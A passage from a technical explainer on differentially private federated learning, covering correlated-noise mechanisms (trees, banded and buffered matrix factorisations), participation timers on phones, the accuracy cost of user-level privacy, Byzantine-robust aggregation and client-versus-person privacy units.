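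The first published version of the analysis did not account for a client contributing to the same node more than once. In the correction, Kairouz and colleagues report that with many passes over the data, DP-FTRL overtakes amplified DP-SGD only at a larger epsilon than they had first stated. With few passes, the epsilon at which it does so is unchanged.

Starting a new tree after every pass keeps passes from sharing nodes, but the noise from each finished tree stays in the model. For 100 passes over 50,000 images at an epsilon of about 23, the noise multiplier must be about 7 with a new tree for each pass, 12 with a new tree every 20 passes, and 32 with a single tree. Before starting a new tree, the server can fill an incomplete one with empty rounds. Extending a tree from 25 rounds to 32 this way cuts the noise variance of the last running sum to a third, because that sum then uses one node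 instead of three.

In experiments, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification at every privacy level. With equal computation, DP-FTRL beat amplified DP-SGD only at larger epsilons, but with modestly more computation it matched amplified DP-SGD at every epsilon.

### From trees to matrices

A tree is only one way to correlate noise. Let X be a matrix whose row t is the sum of clipped updates in round t, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. AX then lists all the running sums. A *matrix factorisation mechanism* writes A as a product BC, adds independent noise Z to CX, and multiplies by B:

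B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

C determines which combinations of the rounds' updates receive noise, and B rebuilds the running sums from them. If C is the identity matrix, every round gets independent noise. For the tree, C has one row per node. When C is square and invertible, the server can get the same result by adding row t of C⁻¹Z to round t's update. That row is fresh noise minus portions of earlier noise.

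A two-round example shows the gain. The server adds Z₁ in round 1 and Z₂ − ½Z₁ in round 2, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws with variance 1. The running sums then have noise variances of 1 and 1.25. The matrix C has rows (1, 0) and (½, 1), so a client that joins only round 1 has a squared sensitivity of 1 + ¼ = 1.25. Matching the privacy of independent noise therefore requires multiplying both variances by 1.25, which gives 1.25 and 1.56, compared with 1 and 2 for independent noise. The average falls from 1.5 to 1.41.

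If the same client may join both rounds, the squared sensitivity is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 with correlated noise, compared with 2 with independent noise. At equal privacy, the variances are 3.25 and 4.06, compared with 2 and 4, so correlated noise is worse in both rounds. It helps only if enough time passes before clients return.

The designer chooses C to minimise the product of two quantities:

- the root-mean-square noise over all the running sums, which depends on B
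- the sensitivity of C, which is the greatest length of Cu over all allowed schedules u

A schedule u has a 1 for each round the client joins and a 0 elsewhere, and MaxP and MinSep determine which schedules are allowed. This form of the sensitivity assumes that C has no negative entries. Some designs minimise the noise in the worst running sum instead of the root-mean-square noise. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) say in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* that it is an open problem which of the two better predicts how well a model learns.

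Finding the worst schedule is NP-hard for a general matrix but easy for some *Toeplitz* matrices. In a Toeplitz matrix, the same sequence of numbers runs down from the diagonal in every column. If that sequence is non-negative and never increases, the worst schedule has a client join in the first round and then rejoin as soon as MinSep allows, up to MaxP times in total.

How much correlated noise helps also depends on A. Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, study running means instead of running sums. For clients that join k times, independent noise gives an error of order √(k ln t / t) after t steps. They prove that no factorisation from the classes common in practice can bring the final error below order √(k/t), so these factorisations can remove at most a factor of √(ln t). For the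 running sums in model training, independent noise is much further from the best possible error.

### Bands and buffers

*Banded* matrix factorisation (BandMF) sets to zero every entry of C that is more than a fixed number of places from the diagonal. If MinSep is at least the width of this band, two participations by one client never affect the same row of CX. The squared sensitivity of P participations is then at most P times that of one, without the extra sensitivity that shared nodes add in the tree. For one production language model, BandMF lowered ρ from the tree's 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else fixed.

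BandMF has to store a past noise vector the size of the model for each round in the band, and typical bands on phones are hundreds of rounds wide. The designer also has to guess MinSep and the number of rounds before training, and results get worse quickly if MinSep turns out to be smaller than the band.

Finding the best matrix numerically also takes a lot of computation. *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization for Differentially Private Model Training* (2024) avoids this search by taking the square root of A (the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself) and setting entries outside a band along the diagonal to zero. *Back to Square Roots* (2025) does the same to the inverse of the square root instead, so each round's noise combines only a few recent draws.

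*Buffered linear Toeplitz* matrices, or BLTs, replace the long store of past noise with a few running summaries. With one buffer, the server does the following in each round:

```
noise  = fresh draw − ω · buffer
buffer = θ · buffer + noise
```

The buffer starts at zero. θ sets how slowly old noise fades from it, and ω sets how much of it the server subtracts. With ω = ½, the first two rounds match the two-round example above. McMahan, Xu and Zhang found that about four buffers were enough, compared with about 11 stored vectors for a tree.

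They compared the mechanisms on next-word prediction with Stack Overflow posts, over 2,052 rounds with MaxP at 6 and MinSep at 342.

| Mechanism | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| BandMF, band of 342 | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, 3 buffers, designed for 6 participations | 23.13% | 24.87% |
| BLT, 5 buffers, designed for 1 participation | 22.40% | 24.63% |
| Tree, with the best possible estimates | 22.54% | 24.47% |

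The three-buffer BLT almost matched BandMF while using 114 times less memory for noise. Designing the matrix for the actual number of participations helped more than adding buffers. BLTs are also less sensitive to a wrong guess of MinSep. In a calculation for two participations, a BLT designed for a MinSep of 400 had less error than BandMF with a band of 400 whenever the actual MinSep was below 390 or above 700.

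### The same z does not mean the same noise

With independent noise, z and P determine the privacy loss. With correlated noise, the loss also depends on C and on when clients return. Xu and colleagues used tree noise with z = 7 for all their Gboard models. The table compares the published ρ for five next-word models with the value that P/(2z²) would give.

| Language | Rounds | MinSep | MaxP | P/(2z²) | Published ρ |
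|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 930 | 212 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| French | 1,280 | 180 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Italian | 1,620 | 303 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 1,980 | 343 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 54 | 8 | 0.08 | 1.86 |

The German figure can be checked by hand. The 930 rounds split into complete trees of 512, 256, 128, 32 and 2 rounds. Suppose a client joins rounds 1, 213, 425 and 637. In the largest tree, its first three participations enter 24 nodes that cover 128 rounds or fewer, each once. They also enter the node for rounds 1–256 twice, the node for rounds 257–512 once, and the top node three times. The sum of the squared counts for this tree is 24 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 38. The fourth participation enters nine nodes in the next tree, each once, which brings the total to 47, and 47/(2 × 7²) ≈ 0.48.

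Independent noise would reach the same ρ with a smaller noise multiplier than the tree's, z = 2.04. But after 930 rounds, the noise in the model would have a standard deviation of about 62S. With the tree, the standard deviation never exceeds 21S, even without the more accurate estimates.

Amplification makes the comparison even less direct. On Stack Overflow, Kairouz and colleagues got an epsilon of about 8.5 both from amplified DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.4 and from DP-FTRL with a noise multiplier of 2.33. McMahan, Xu and Zhang avoid this problem by dividing σ, the noise level in units of the clip norm, by the sensitivity of C. For the resulting value, α, ρ is always 1/(2α²). The German model has an α of 7/√47, or about 1.02.

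The French, Italian and Mexican models all have a MaxP of 5, but ρ falls as the minimum spacing (MinSep) rises, even though the runs get longer. Independent noise would give all three the same ρ.

### How a timer on the phone sets MinSep

The server can't recognise a returning phone, so each phone has to limit how often it takes part. After taking part, it starts a timer and doesn't make itself available again until the timer runs out. Google sets the timer in multiples of 24 hours because the number of available phones rises and falls over the day.

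A timer measures hours, but the guarantee depends on rounds, and training speed varies. Google can therefore calculate the exact MinSep and MaxP only after training, from the times at which rounds finished. The German model, for example, trained for 930 rounds, and its shortest gap was 212 rounds. If every gap had been that short, a phone could have participated five times, but other gaps were longer, so MaxP was 4. The guarantee also depends on each phone enforcing its timer. If one failed to, its owner could lose more privacy than the published figure allows.

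MinSep has a ceiling. If no phone may return for b rounds, those b rounds need b full cohorts of different phones, so

MinSep ≤ population / cohort size

Gboard had an estimated 4.21 million eligible phones for Spanish in Spain. With 6,500 phones per round, MinSep can't exceed about 647. A 24-hour timer gave a MinSep of 313, and a 144-hour timer gave 526. The increase helped lower ρ from 0.81 to 0.35 in runs of about the same length. If the timer is too long, too few phones are eligible and training stalls.

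With a population of a million, MinSep can be at most 153. A phone could then join about twenty times over 3,000 rounds, and Xu and colleagues consider strong guarantees difficult in such a case. A smaller cohort would allow a larger MinSep, but the noise would be averaged over fewer phones. Xu and colleagues calculate that a larger cohort with proportionally more noise usually gives stronger privacy, even though it lowers the maximum MinSep.

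Daly and colleagues calculate that the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee jumps each time training becomes long enough for some phone to join once more. They recommend choosing the number of rounds and the cohort size so that training ends just before a jump.

### Combining correlated noise with sampling

Sampling can still amplify privacy when the noise is correlated. Suppose a server in a data centre divides its users into b groups, cycles through the groups, and draws each round's cohort at random from one group. If the matrix C has a band of width b, a user's possible participations never overlap in CX. We can then account for them as separate sampled releases, with b times the usual sampling rate and 1/b as many rounds.

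A wider band cancels more noise but weakens amplification. A band width of one gives ordinary DP-FedAvg. At the other extreme, the width b equals the population divided by the cohort size, so every member of the group takes part and client selection is no longer random.

*Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) found that amplified BandMF had the lowest error in every setting among the mechanisms it compared, but it recommends the unamplified version for federated training, where sampling isn't feasible. *Back to Square Roots* tested methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with amplification for every method. At ε = 9 and after ten passes, accuracy was 44.6% for DP-SGD, 49.8% for the banded square root and 61.8% for the version with a banded inverse.

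Other sampling schemes need their own privacy accounting. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) compares how much several of them reduce the error of banded noise. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses random sampling with a minimum gap between a client's participations, which resembles how a phone's timer works.

The best matrix for training with amplification may not be the best without it. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compared factorisations for 2,048 steps and eight participations, using random allocation in each pass. When the privacy requirement was strict, its new matrices had the lowest error, lower even than a BandMF matrix designed for amplification. BandMF was still the best without amplification.

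The random draw is still the obstacle for phones. Daly and colleagues describe a Google system that partly removes it. Phones upload encrypted training data in advance, and only an approved program inside a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. A trusted execution environment is hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and proves which program is running. Because the program doesn't have to wait for phones to become available, it can space out each phone's participations as evenly as possible.

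For an English model with 5,000 rounds and 11.8 million uploads, MinSep rose from 561 to 1,822 and MaxP fell from 8 to 3. The noise multiplier needed for a ρ of 0.232 fell from 9.54 to 5.16. None of this gain comes from amplification, because the draw isn't secret. The operator can't read the uploads but can see which ones the program uses in each round. Daly and colleagues suggest either shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them.

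## What does user-level protection cost in accuracy, and do more records per client help?

In McMahan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, user-level privacy lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points and took about sixty times the computation. These figures depended on having hundreds of thousands of users with equal amounts of text. The loss of accuracy or the added computation is greater when there are fewer users or when users differ widely.

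### The Reddit experiment

The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. It had 1.35 million weights, which made it small enough for a phone. McMahan and colleagues measured how often its top prediction for the next word was correct on about 75,000 words of held-out posts. The table gives the results after 5,000 rounds. All the private runs have z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

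| Expected clients per round | Noise per weight | ε with 763,430 users | ε with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | no guarantee | no guarantee | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 4.63 | 1.15 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 0.006 | 2.31 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 0.012 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

Plain training reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds with 100 clients per round, while the private model needed 4,980 rounds with 5,000 clients per round. Without noise, larger cohorts bring diminishing returns, so most of the extra computation served only to reduce the effect of the noise. McMahan and colleagues started from random weights, which is harder, and expected that starting from a model trained on public text would reduce the computation needed.

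Training on the wrong kind of text can reduce accuracy much more than privacy protection does. In a separate comparison, a model trained on public social media posts was 2.5 points less accurate on keyboard-like text than one trained on that kind of text. A developer who can use real typing only under a privacy guarantee may therefore still get a better model than by training on public posts.

Noise could also have pushed the model towards suggesting common words, because rare words appear in few updates and the noise might mask them. McMahan and colleagues counted how many of each model's top ten suggestions were among the most frequent words, and found little difference until the noise was strong enough to make the whole model worse. They also did not need to change the clip norm or the noise for larger vocabularies of 20,000 and 30,000 words.

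The experiment has two weaknesses. McMahan and colleagues estimated the 17.49% from a run with 100 clients per round, a shortcut they had checked only up to 1,250 clients. They also gave every user the same amount of text, which meant removing anyone with fewer than 1,600 words. Real keyboard users type very different amounts, so their updates differ more in length and direction, and clipping harms accuracy more.

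### What clipping does when clients differ

If every client's change has the same length, clipping shortens them all equally. The average keeps its direction, and the server can make up for the lost length with a larger step. If the lengths differ, clipping shortens the longest changes most, which reduces those clients' influence on the average.

The earlier example of three clients training a single number, with best values of −0.5, −0.5 and 8 and a mean of 2.33, shows the bias. Suppose each client trains to its own best value and then clips its change to at most 1. When the shared model is at 0, the first two clients each send −0.5, and the third clips its change from 8 to 1. These changes cancel, so training stops at 0 instead of 2.33.

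Shorter local training avoids the problem. If each client moves less than about 18% of the way to its own best value, no client's change exceeds the clip norm when the model is at 2.33, and training settles there. Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable local step sizes exist for every linear regression problem. But small steps usually require more rounds, and every round adds to the privacy loss.

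For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the training error that includes terms for how unevenly clipping scales the clients' changes. If each client uses all its records at every step, the unevenness caused by random batches disappears, but the unevenness caused by differences between clients remains.

In tests of clipping without noise, the clip norm was set to half the average length of the clients' changes. AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, lost 0.19 points of accuracy on handwritten digits when every client had an even mix of digits, and 3.60 points when each client had mostly two digits. ResNet-18, a newer design, lost only 0.02 and 0.10 points, because its changes had similar lengths across clients.

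Zhang and colleagues then added noise for user-level privacy, with 1,920 clients, 80 of them in each round. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, at ε = 1.5.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | 616,000 | 51.90% | 7.39 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 66.01% | 4.83 | −0.18 |
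| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 76.36% | 0.53 | 5.15 |

ResNet-18 lost the least accuracy from clipping and the most from noise. The loss from noise is consistent with its size, since random noise is drawn separately for every weight. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that private training needs a well-structured network without too many weights or layers, but ResNet-18 was still the most accurate of the three, at about 70.7%. The clients in this test also had unusually similar data, because each held 500 of the 50,000 training images and the average image was on about nineteen clients. The clip norm came from a run without privacy, which a real deployment would have to account for.

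Some methods try to shorten each client's change to the model before clipping it. Cheng and colleagues penalize long changes and also have each client set some entries of its change to zero. The client multiplies each entry by the corresponding gradient to estimate how much the entry matters, and in each layer it keeps only the entries with the largest products.

### Why small populations suffer most

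A server can dilute the noise by enlarging the cohort, but only up to the size of the population. Suppose all N clients join every one of T rounds. A total privacy loss of ρ requires z = √(T/(2ρ)), and each weight in the average gets noise of zS/N. For a model with d weights, the noise that builds up over the whole run is a vector with a length of about

√T · √d · zS/N = TS · √d / (N√(2ρ))

Clipped changes can move the model by at most TS in total, and only if they all point the same way in every round. Dividing the noise by this limit gives

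noise / largest possible signal = √d / (N√(2ρ))

The ratio does not depend on the clip norm or the number of rounds, so adjusting them can't compensate for too few clients. For the Reddit model, √d is about 1,162. With ρ = 0.5, which is an epsilon of 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is 11.6 for 100 clients, 0.12 for 10,000 and 0.0015 for 763,430. A consortium of 100 hospitals could not train this model from scratch with that guarantee, even if all their updates were identical.

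Selecting a random fraction q of the clients each round saves computation and leaves accuracy about the same. The privacy loss per round falls roughly with q², so the noise multiplier z can fall in proportion to q. The cohort shrinks by the same factor, so the noise in the average stays the same. This holds until z gets down to around 1, where privacy amplification from sampling weakens.

Zhang and colleagues reach the same dependence by another route. The best error they can guarantee is of order √d/(Nε), apart from logarithmic factors.

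### Why more records can reduce the noise

The analysis so far treats a client's update as an arbitrary vector of length S. If clients resemble each other, a client with many records has a more predictable update, and the server can use that to add less noise.

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Suppose each of n clients holds m records, and every record is an independent draw from one distribution that all clients share. Let μ be the mean of that distribution, and v the average squared distance between a single record and μ. One client's average x̄ differs from μ by

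x̄ − μ = (1/m) Σ (x_j − μ)

When we square this, the products of different records average to zero because the draws are independent. Only the m squared terms remain:

E‖x̄ − μ‖² = (1/m²) · m · v = v/m

A client's average therefore typically lies within about √(v/m) of μ.

More records per client reduce the noise only if the server also shrinks the clipping region. If it clips every client's average to the full range that a single record could take, the noise must be large enough to mask a change across that whole range, whatever the value of m. The server therefore uses part of the privacy budget to estimate μ roughly, then clips each client's average to a ball around that estimate, with a radius τ somewhat larger than √(v/m). Replacing one client's data then moves the overall mean by at most 2τ/n, so the noise falls in proportion to 1/(n√m).

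Suppose a keyboard developer wants to know what share of messages contain an emoji, and the true share is 30% for everyone. With 100 messages per person, the observed individual shares have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An interval extending five standard deviations either side of 30% covers practically everyone and is 46 points wide, compared with 100 points for the full range. With 10,000 messages per person, the interval is only 4.6 points wide, so the developer can add a tenth as much noise for the same privacy.

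Adding people reduces the noise faster than adding messages per person. Doubling the number of people, n, halves the noise, while the number of messages per person, m, has to quadruple for the same effect. User-level privacy still requires about √m times more noise than sample-level privacy, which only has to hide the effect of a single message on the mean, an amount of order 1/(nm).

Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, proved that the privacy cost falls with 1/√m and 1/n for several problems, including mean estimation in high dimensions and the training of models with smooth or convex losses. Liu, Suresh and colleagues had studied user-level privacy for discrete distributions, such as word frequencies, in 2020. For that problem, the number of users needed is now known up to logarithmic factors:

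n ≈ k / (εα√m) + k / (α²m)

Here k is the number of possible values and α is the error allowed. The first term is the number of users needed for privacy, and the second is the number needed to limit ordinary sampling error. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an error of 0.1, ε = 1 and one record per user, the terms are 100,000 and a million, ignoring constants, so sampling error dominates. With 100 records per user, both are 10,000. With 10,000 records, they are 1,000 and 100, so privacy accounts for nearly all the users needed.

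Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023), in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, explained why √m appears repeatedly. They start with any algorithm that has sample-level privacy and run it on random data. When one user's m records are replaced with m fresh draws from the same distribution, some replacements raise the privacy loss and others lower it, so the total grows roughly as √m, whereas the group privacy bound grows as m. Their method first tests, privately, whether the actual dataset is close to one where the √m growth fails. If it is, the method returns no answer. Otherwise it runs the original algorithm, and the part of the user requirement that is due to privacy shrinks by a factor of about √m.

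Earlier general methods worked only if each user had enough records to solve the problem alone. Ghazi and colleagues' method works with a few records per user, but Charles and colleagues note that its worst-case running time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of records, which rules it out for language models.

### What happens when clients are not alike

All these gains assume that users' records come from the same distribution or, in some of Levy and colleagues' results, from similar ones. When that assumption fails, accuracy falls, but the privacy guarantee still holds because clipping and testing protect people with unusual data too.

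In the emoji example, suppose that people's habits vary around the 30% average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The observed shares then have a standard deviation of 11.0 points with 100 messages each and 10.0 points with 10,000. The hundredfold increase in data reduces the standard deviation by only 9%, because more messages show each person's habits more precisely but don't reduce the differences between people.

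In the worst case, extra records per client don't improve accuracy. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, consider clients who each hold m copies of one record, with a different record for each client. Such a client contributes no more information than a client with one record, so a bound that covers arbitrary data can't improve with m.

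Chua and colleagues checked how well real text suits an algorithm by Asi and Liu that has the best known error guarantee for convex problems. At each step, the algorithm tests whether the users' average gradients are close together. If they are, it removes outliers and adds less noise. In most settings, it beat ordinary clipping only when the gradients were within about a tenth of the clip norm of each other. On the Enron emails and the book summaries, they were about one clip norm apart, so the algorithm would almost never have reached its low-noise step.

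*Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) calls existing algorithms impractical for many large problems, partly because the number of users must grow polynomially with the number of model parameters. Most proofs assume that every user has the same number of records. *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (Pla, Vono and Richard) drops that assumption for users who add noise themselves, but the server needs the distribution of record counts across the population, though not any individual user's count.

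### More records or more clients per round?

Fine-tuning experiments by Charles and colleagues show how much of the √m saving remains in practice. They compared sampling records under a per-user cap with sampling whole users, using their datasets of Stack Overflow posts (about 400 training examples per user) and news articles (about 80 per website). Each training step had a fixed gradient budget, equal to the number of users in the step times the number of records taken from each.

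When sampling users on Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best way to split that budget was to add users with one record each until there were 512, and only then add a second record per user. For every budget tested, the best split had at least ten times as many users as records per user. Earlier federated experiments on the same data had used 1,000 clients with 256 records each. Using 4,096 clients with 64 records each gave a lower loss for about the same computation.

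On phone keyboards, communication limits federated training more than computation does, so training uses more records from each client than would be best for accuracy alone.

Charles and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of users and records, and repeatedly doubling whichever reduces the noise more. Doubling the users allows a lower noise level, which a privacy accountant can compute. Doubling the records shortens each user's average gradient by an amount that depends on the data. They estimated this amount from a sample of users, but in a real system the estimate would need its own privacy protection.

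With these settings, both sampling methods improved on the model without fine-tuning in every test. Sampling users had its greatest advantage on Stack Overflow when epsilon was small or the computing budget was large. In a test on artificial data, with 256 users and 16 records each, taking more records per user helped most when each user's own records varied widely.

The results on the news articles were less clear. The 2024 paper says that sampling users did better, especially with a large compute budget or a small epsilon (stronger privacy). In their 2025 summary, Ganesh and Charles say that sampling records did better with small compute budgets and with stronger privacy. The accounts are consistent about compute budgets but contradict each other about which method does better under stronger privacy.

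The stated epsilons also guarantee less privacy than they appear to. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if they had sampled the data randomly, but in practice they shuffled it, and they say that guarantees for sensitive data should not be reported this way. For the news articles, they also assumed ten times as many websites as the dataset contains. When they varied the assumed number from the true count to a hundred times that count, record sampling gained more than user sampling from the larger population, while user sampling gained more from extra computation.

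Chua and colleagues ran a similar comparison on smaller datasets. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on the Enron emails (lower is better) when each training step samples senders and takes a fixed number of emails from each.

| Emails per sender in each step | No privacy noise | User-level ε = 8 | User-level ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.87 | 30.12 | 34.37 |
| 5 | 19.67 | 30.29 | 35.02 |
| 10 | 18.64 | 29.87 | 34.01 |

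Increasing the number of emails per sender from two to ten improved perplexity by 4.2 without noise, but by only about 0.3 at either privacy level. The noise seems to remove much of the benefit of extra data. Five emails did worse than two at both privacy levels, although Chua and colleagues describe the improvement as steady. Joining all of a sender's emails and sampling random stretches of the text worked slightly better than choosing whole emails.

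After tuning, sampling senders gave a perplexity of 33.36 at ε = 1, and sampling emails under a per-sender cap gave 33.50. At ε = 8 the figures were 28.32 and 28.51. These gaps are tiny compared with the accuracy lost to privacy, and the order at ε = 8 is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 28.23 for capped emails chosen by length. The capped method was also at a disadvantage because the program repeated emails when a sender had fewer than the cap, and the median sender had only two. Its accuracy also depends more on choosing the right clip norm, though it is easier to add to existing training software.

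Later work has mostly adopted sampling by user. *How to DP-fy Your Data* repeats that user sampling often performs better at equal computation, but says that the advantage is largest when data varies *between* users. The artificial-data test by Charles and colleagues varied the data *within* each user, and the two kinds of variation have opposite effects in the emoji example. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies user sampling to a much smaller problem. It uses the private Enron emails only to learn how heavily to weight different public datasets. The noise is added to a set of mixture weights instead of millions of model weights, which the ratio √d/N suggests should reduce the accuracy lost with a small population.

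### Clients that send corrupted updates

Some clients may send harmful updates because of a bug, poisoned data or a deliberate attack. Researchers call a client *Byzantine* if it may send anything and coordinate with others. Clipping limits each client to an update of length S, but if 250 clients in a cohort of 1,000 all send updates of that length in the same direction, they still move the average by S/4 in every round.

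Defences against corrupted updates usually discard or discount outliers, which is hard to combine with privacy. An honest client with unusual data also looks like an outlier, and noise makes honest and corrupted updates harder to tell apart. Some robust averages, such as the median, can also change a lot when one client changes its update. Adding clients doesn't reduce their worst-case sensitivity, so a larger cohort no longer reduces the noise.

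Xiang and colleagues worked out how much error is unavoidable when f of n clients are Byzantine and the honest ones have user-level privacy. They measure error by the squared length of the gradient that remains at the end of training, which would be zero at the best model for the honest clients. In the worst case, any method leaves an error of at least the order of

(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · dG² ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

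where G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The result holds for fewer than n/2 Byzantine clients and for epsilon below 1.

The first term is the error from corrupted updates. A Byzantine client can pose as an honest one with unusual data, which is easier when honest clients differ more. Recruiting more clients doesn't reduce this error if the same fraction is corrupt. The second term is the error from privacy. With f = 0 it is the square of the usual √d/(nε), apart from G and the logarithm. If a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, it grows by a factor of 1.25/0.75², or about 2.2. The error with both protections is therefore little more than the sum of the errors with each alone.

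Xiang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. For each model weight, the server sorts the clients' values, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest. With 1,000 clients and f = 250, it averages 500 values. Changing one honest client's value then shifts the result by at most 1/500 of the change. That is twice the shift in a plain average, but it still shrinks as the number of clients grows.

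Before sorting, the server blends each client's message with the noisy result of the previous round. That result is already public, so reusing it adds no privacy loss. Blending reduces each new message's influence on the result, so the server can add less noise. Without this step, the error bound for neural networks grows with the number of rounds.

For strongly convex problems, where the loss has a single minimum, the algorithm's remaining error matches the lower bound up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For neural networks, which aren't convex, a gap remains in the privacy term. An earlier method by Allouah and colleagues doesn't need a trusted server, but its bound on the extra privacy error caused by Byzantine clients is about n times larger when the model has more weights than there are clients.

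The trimmed average was the most accurate defence under user-level privacy in tests on images of handwritten digits and clothing, where 250 of 1,000 clients were corrupted and each client had two image classes. Most of the other robust averages were too inaccurate to be useful once the server added the noise they required for privacy.

A phone keyboard would need a different version of the algorithm. Every client sends one gradient in every round, and Xiang and colleagues leave multiple local steps per round to future work. The server also sorts the clients' values, so it has to see each one and can't use a secure aggregation protocol that reveals only their sum.

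## What if a client is not one person?

DP-FedAvg hides whether any one client took part in training. The clipping and noise apply to client updates, and the proof doesn't involve the people behind them. Client-level and user-level privacy are the same only when each person has exactly one client. Kato and colleagues note that research on federated training across phones assumes that one device holds all of a user's records. A family sharing a tablet causes no problem, because hiding everything on the tablet also hides each person's data. The assumption fails for a person with two phones or a patient with records at two hospitals.

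In the December 2023 draft of the guidelines that NIST finalised in March 2025, Near and colleagues describe the unit of privacy as in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon. They recommend user-level privacy as the default. To check whether a weaker unit is good enough, they suggest writing down two situations that an attacker would like to tell apart and asking whether the matching datasets are adjacent. If they are not, the guarantee doesn't rule out the attacker telling the situations apart.

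The draft's main example is a shop that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, most of them to one customer. An attacker wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. The datasets for these two cases differ by well over a hundred purchases, so a guarantee for single purchases isn't enough to protect the customer, but a user-level guarantee is. Similarly, privacy for single taxi trips may not hide where a regular passenger lives. A cap on each person's records per day protects what they do on any one day, but not habits they repeat daily. The draft lists only events and individuals as common units, but the test works equally well for clients.

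### One person, two devices

Ana types on a phone and a tablet, and both take part in training. An attacker wants to know whether she has been writing about an illness. If she wrote about it on both devices, the datasets with and without that writing differ in two clients, so they aren't adjacent under a client-level guarantee. Someone who posts from two accounts has the same problem when a dataset groups posts by account.

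The group-privacy lemma works for clients as it does for records. Two clients turn a guarantee of (ε, δ) into

(2ε, (1 + e^ε) δ)

For the Reddit run, an epsilon of 1.97 at δ = 10⁻⁹ becomes 3.94 at a delta of about 8 × 10⁻⁹. Ana's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 51, compared with 7 for someone with one device. Keeping delta at 10⁻⁹ raises epsilon to about 4.4.

Without amplification by sampling, Ana's privacy loss depends on whether her two devices join the same rounds. Suppose the noise is independent and large enough to give one device ρ = 0.5 over the whole run. If the devices never share a round, Ana takes part twice as often, and ρ doubles to 1. If they always share a round, together they can shift each total by 2S, and ρ quadruples to 2.

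| Ana's devices | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Two, never in the same round | 1 | 8.4 |
| Two, always in the same round | 2 | 12.5 |

The accounting for correlated noise relies on a minimum separation (MinSep) between the rounds a client joins. This separation doesn't hold for Ana as a person, because each device runs its own timer and her tablet can join the round right after her phone. The general bound for two clients still applies, so her ρ is at most four times the original. For the German Gboard model, whose guarantee is per device, the bound on ρ rises from 0.48 to 1.92, and epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁶ rises from 5.6 to 12.2.

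Halving the clip norm on both devices would restore Ana's original protection, since together they could then shift the total by at most S. But each device would need information that the other exists, which a keyboard server can't provide because it can't even recognise a returning phone.

### One client, many people

When the clients are hospitals, the client is too large a unit. A client-level guarantee hides whether a hospital took part. This protects every patient whose records are all in that hospital, but it requires a lot of noise relative to the updates. By the earlier estimate, 100 hospitals are too few to train even a model the size of the Reddit one from scratch with ρ = 0.5. With ten hospitals, the noise would be ten times as large relative to the updates as with 100.

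Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, argue that hiding a hospital's participation is also the wrong aim. They call a client such as a hospital, bank or school a *silo*. Privacy rules usually concern the people in the records, and the law may require a silo to disclose publicly that it takes part. Client-level methods also tend to set one privacy target for all silos, although silos in different states may face different rules. And because all silos typically join every round, sampling them can't reduce the privacy loss.

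Their alternative is *silo-specific sample-level DP*. Silo k chooses its own ε_k and δ_k, and its final model must satisfy (ε_k, δ_k)-differential privacy with respect to the records in that silo. Each hospital trains with DP-SGD and sends the resulting model update to the server. This protects a phone's owner poorly because one person's data spans many records, but it suits a hospital better, since each record may belong to a different patient.

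Each hospital adds noise before sending its update, so patients don't need to trust the server or the other hospitals. By post-processing, joining the federation causes no more privacy loss than training alone with the same noisy steps. Joining can also improve accuracy, because the silos' noise is independent and partly cancels in the average. With 23 equally noisy silos, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √23, or about 4.8.

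Liu and colleagues observed this benefit on data from 23 road sensors that identify passing vehicles. Without privacy, each sensor did better with its own model than with the shared one because conditions differ between roads, but with enough noise the shared model did better. Fine-tuning the shared model locally often didn't help, since the noise stopped cancelling once each sensor trained alone.

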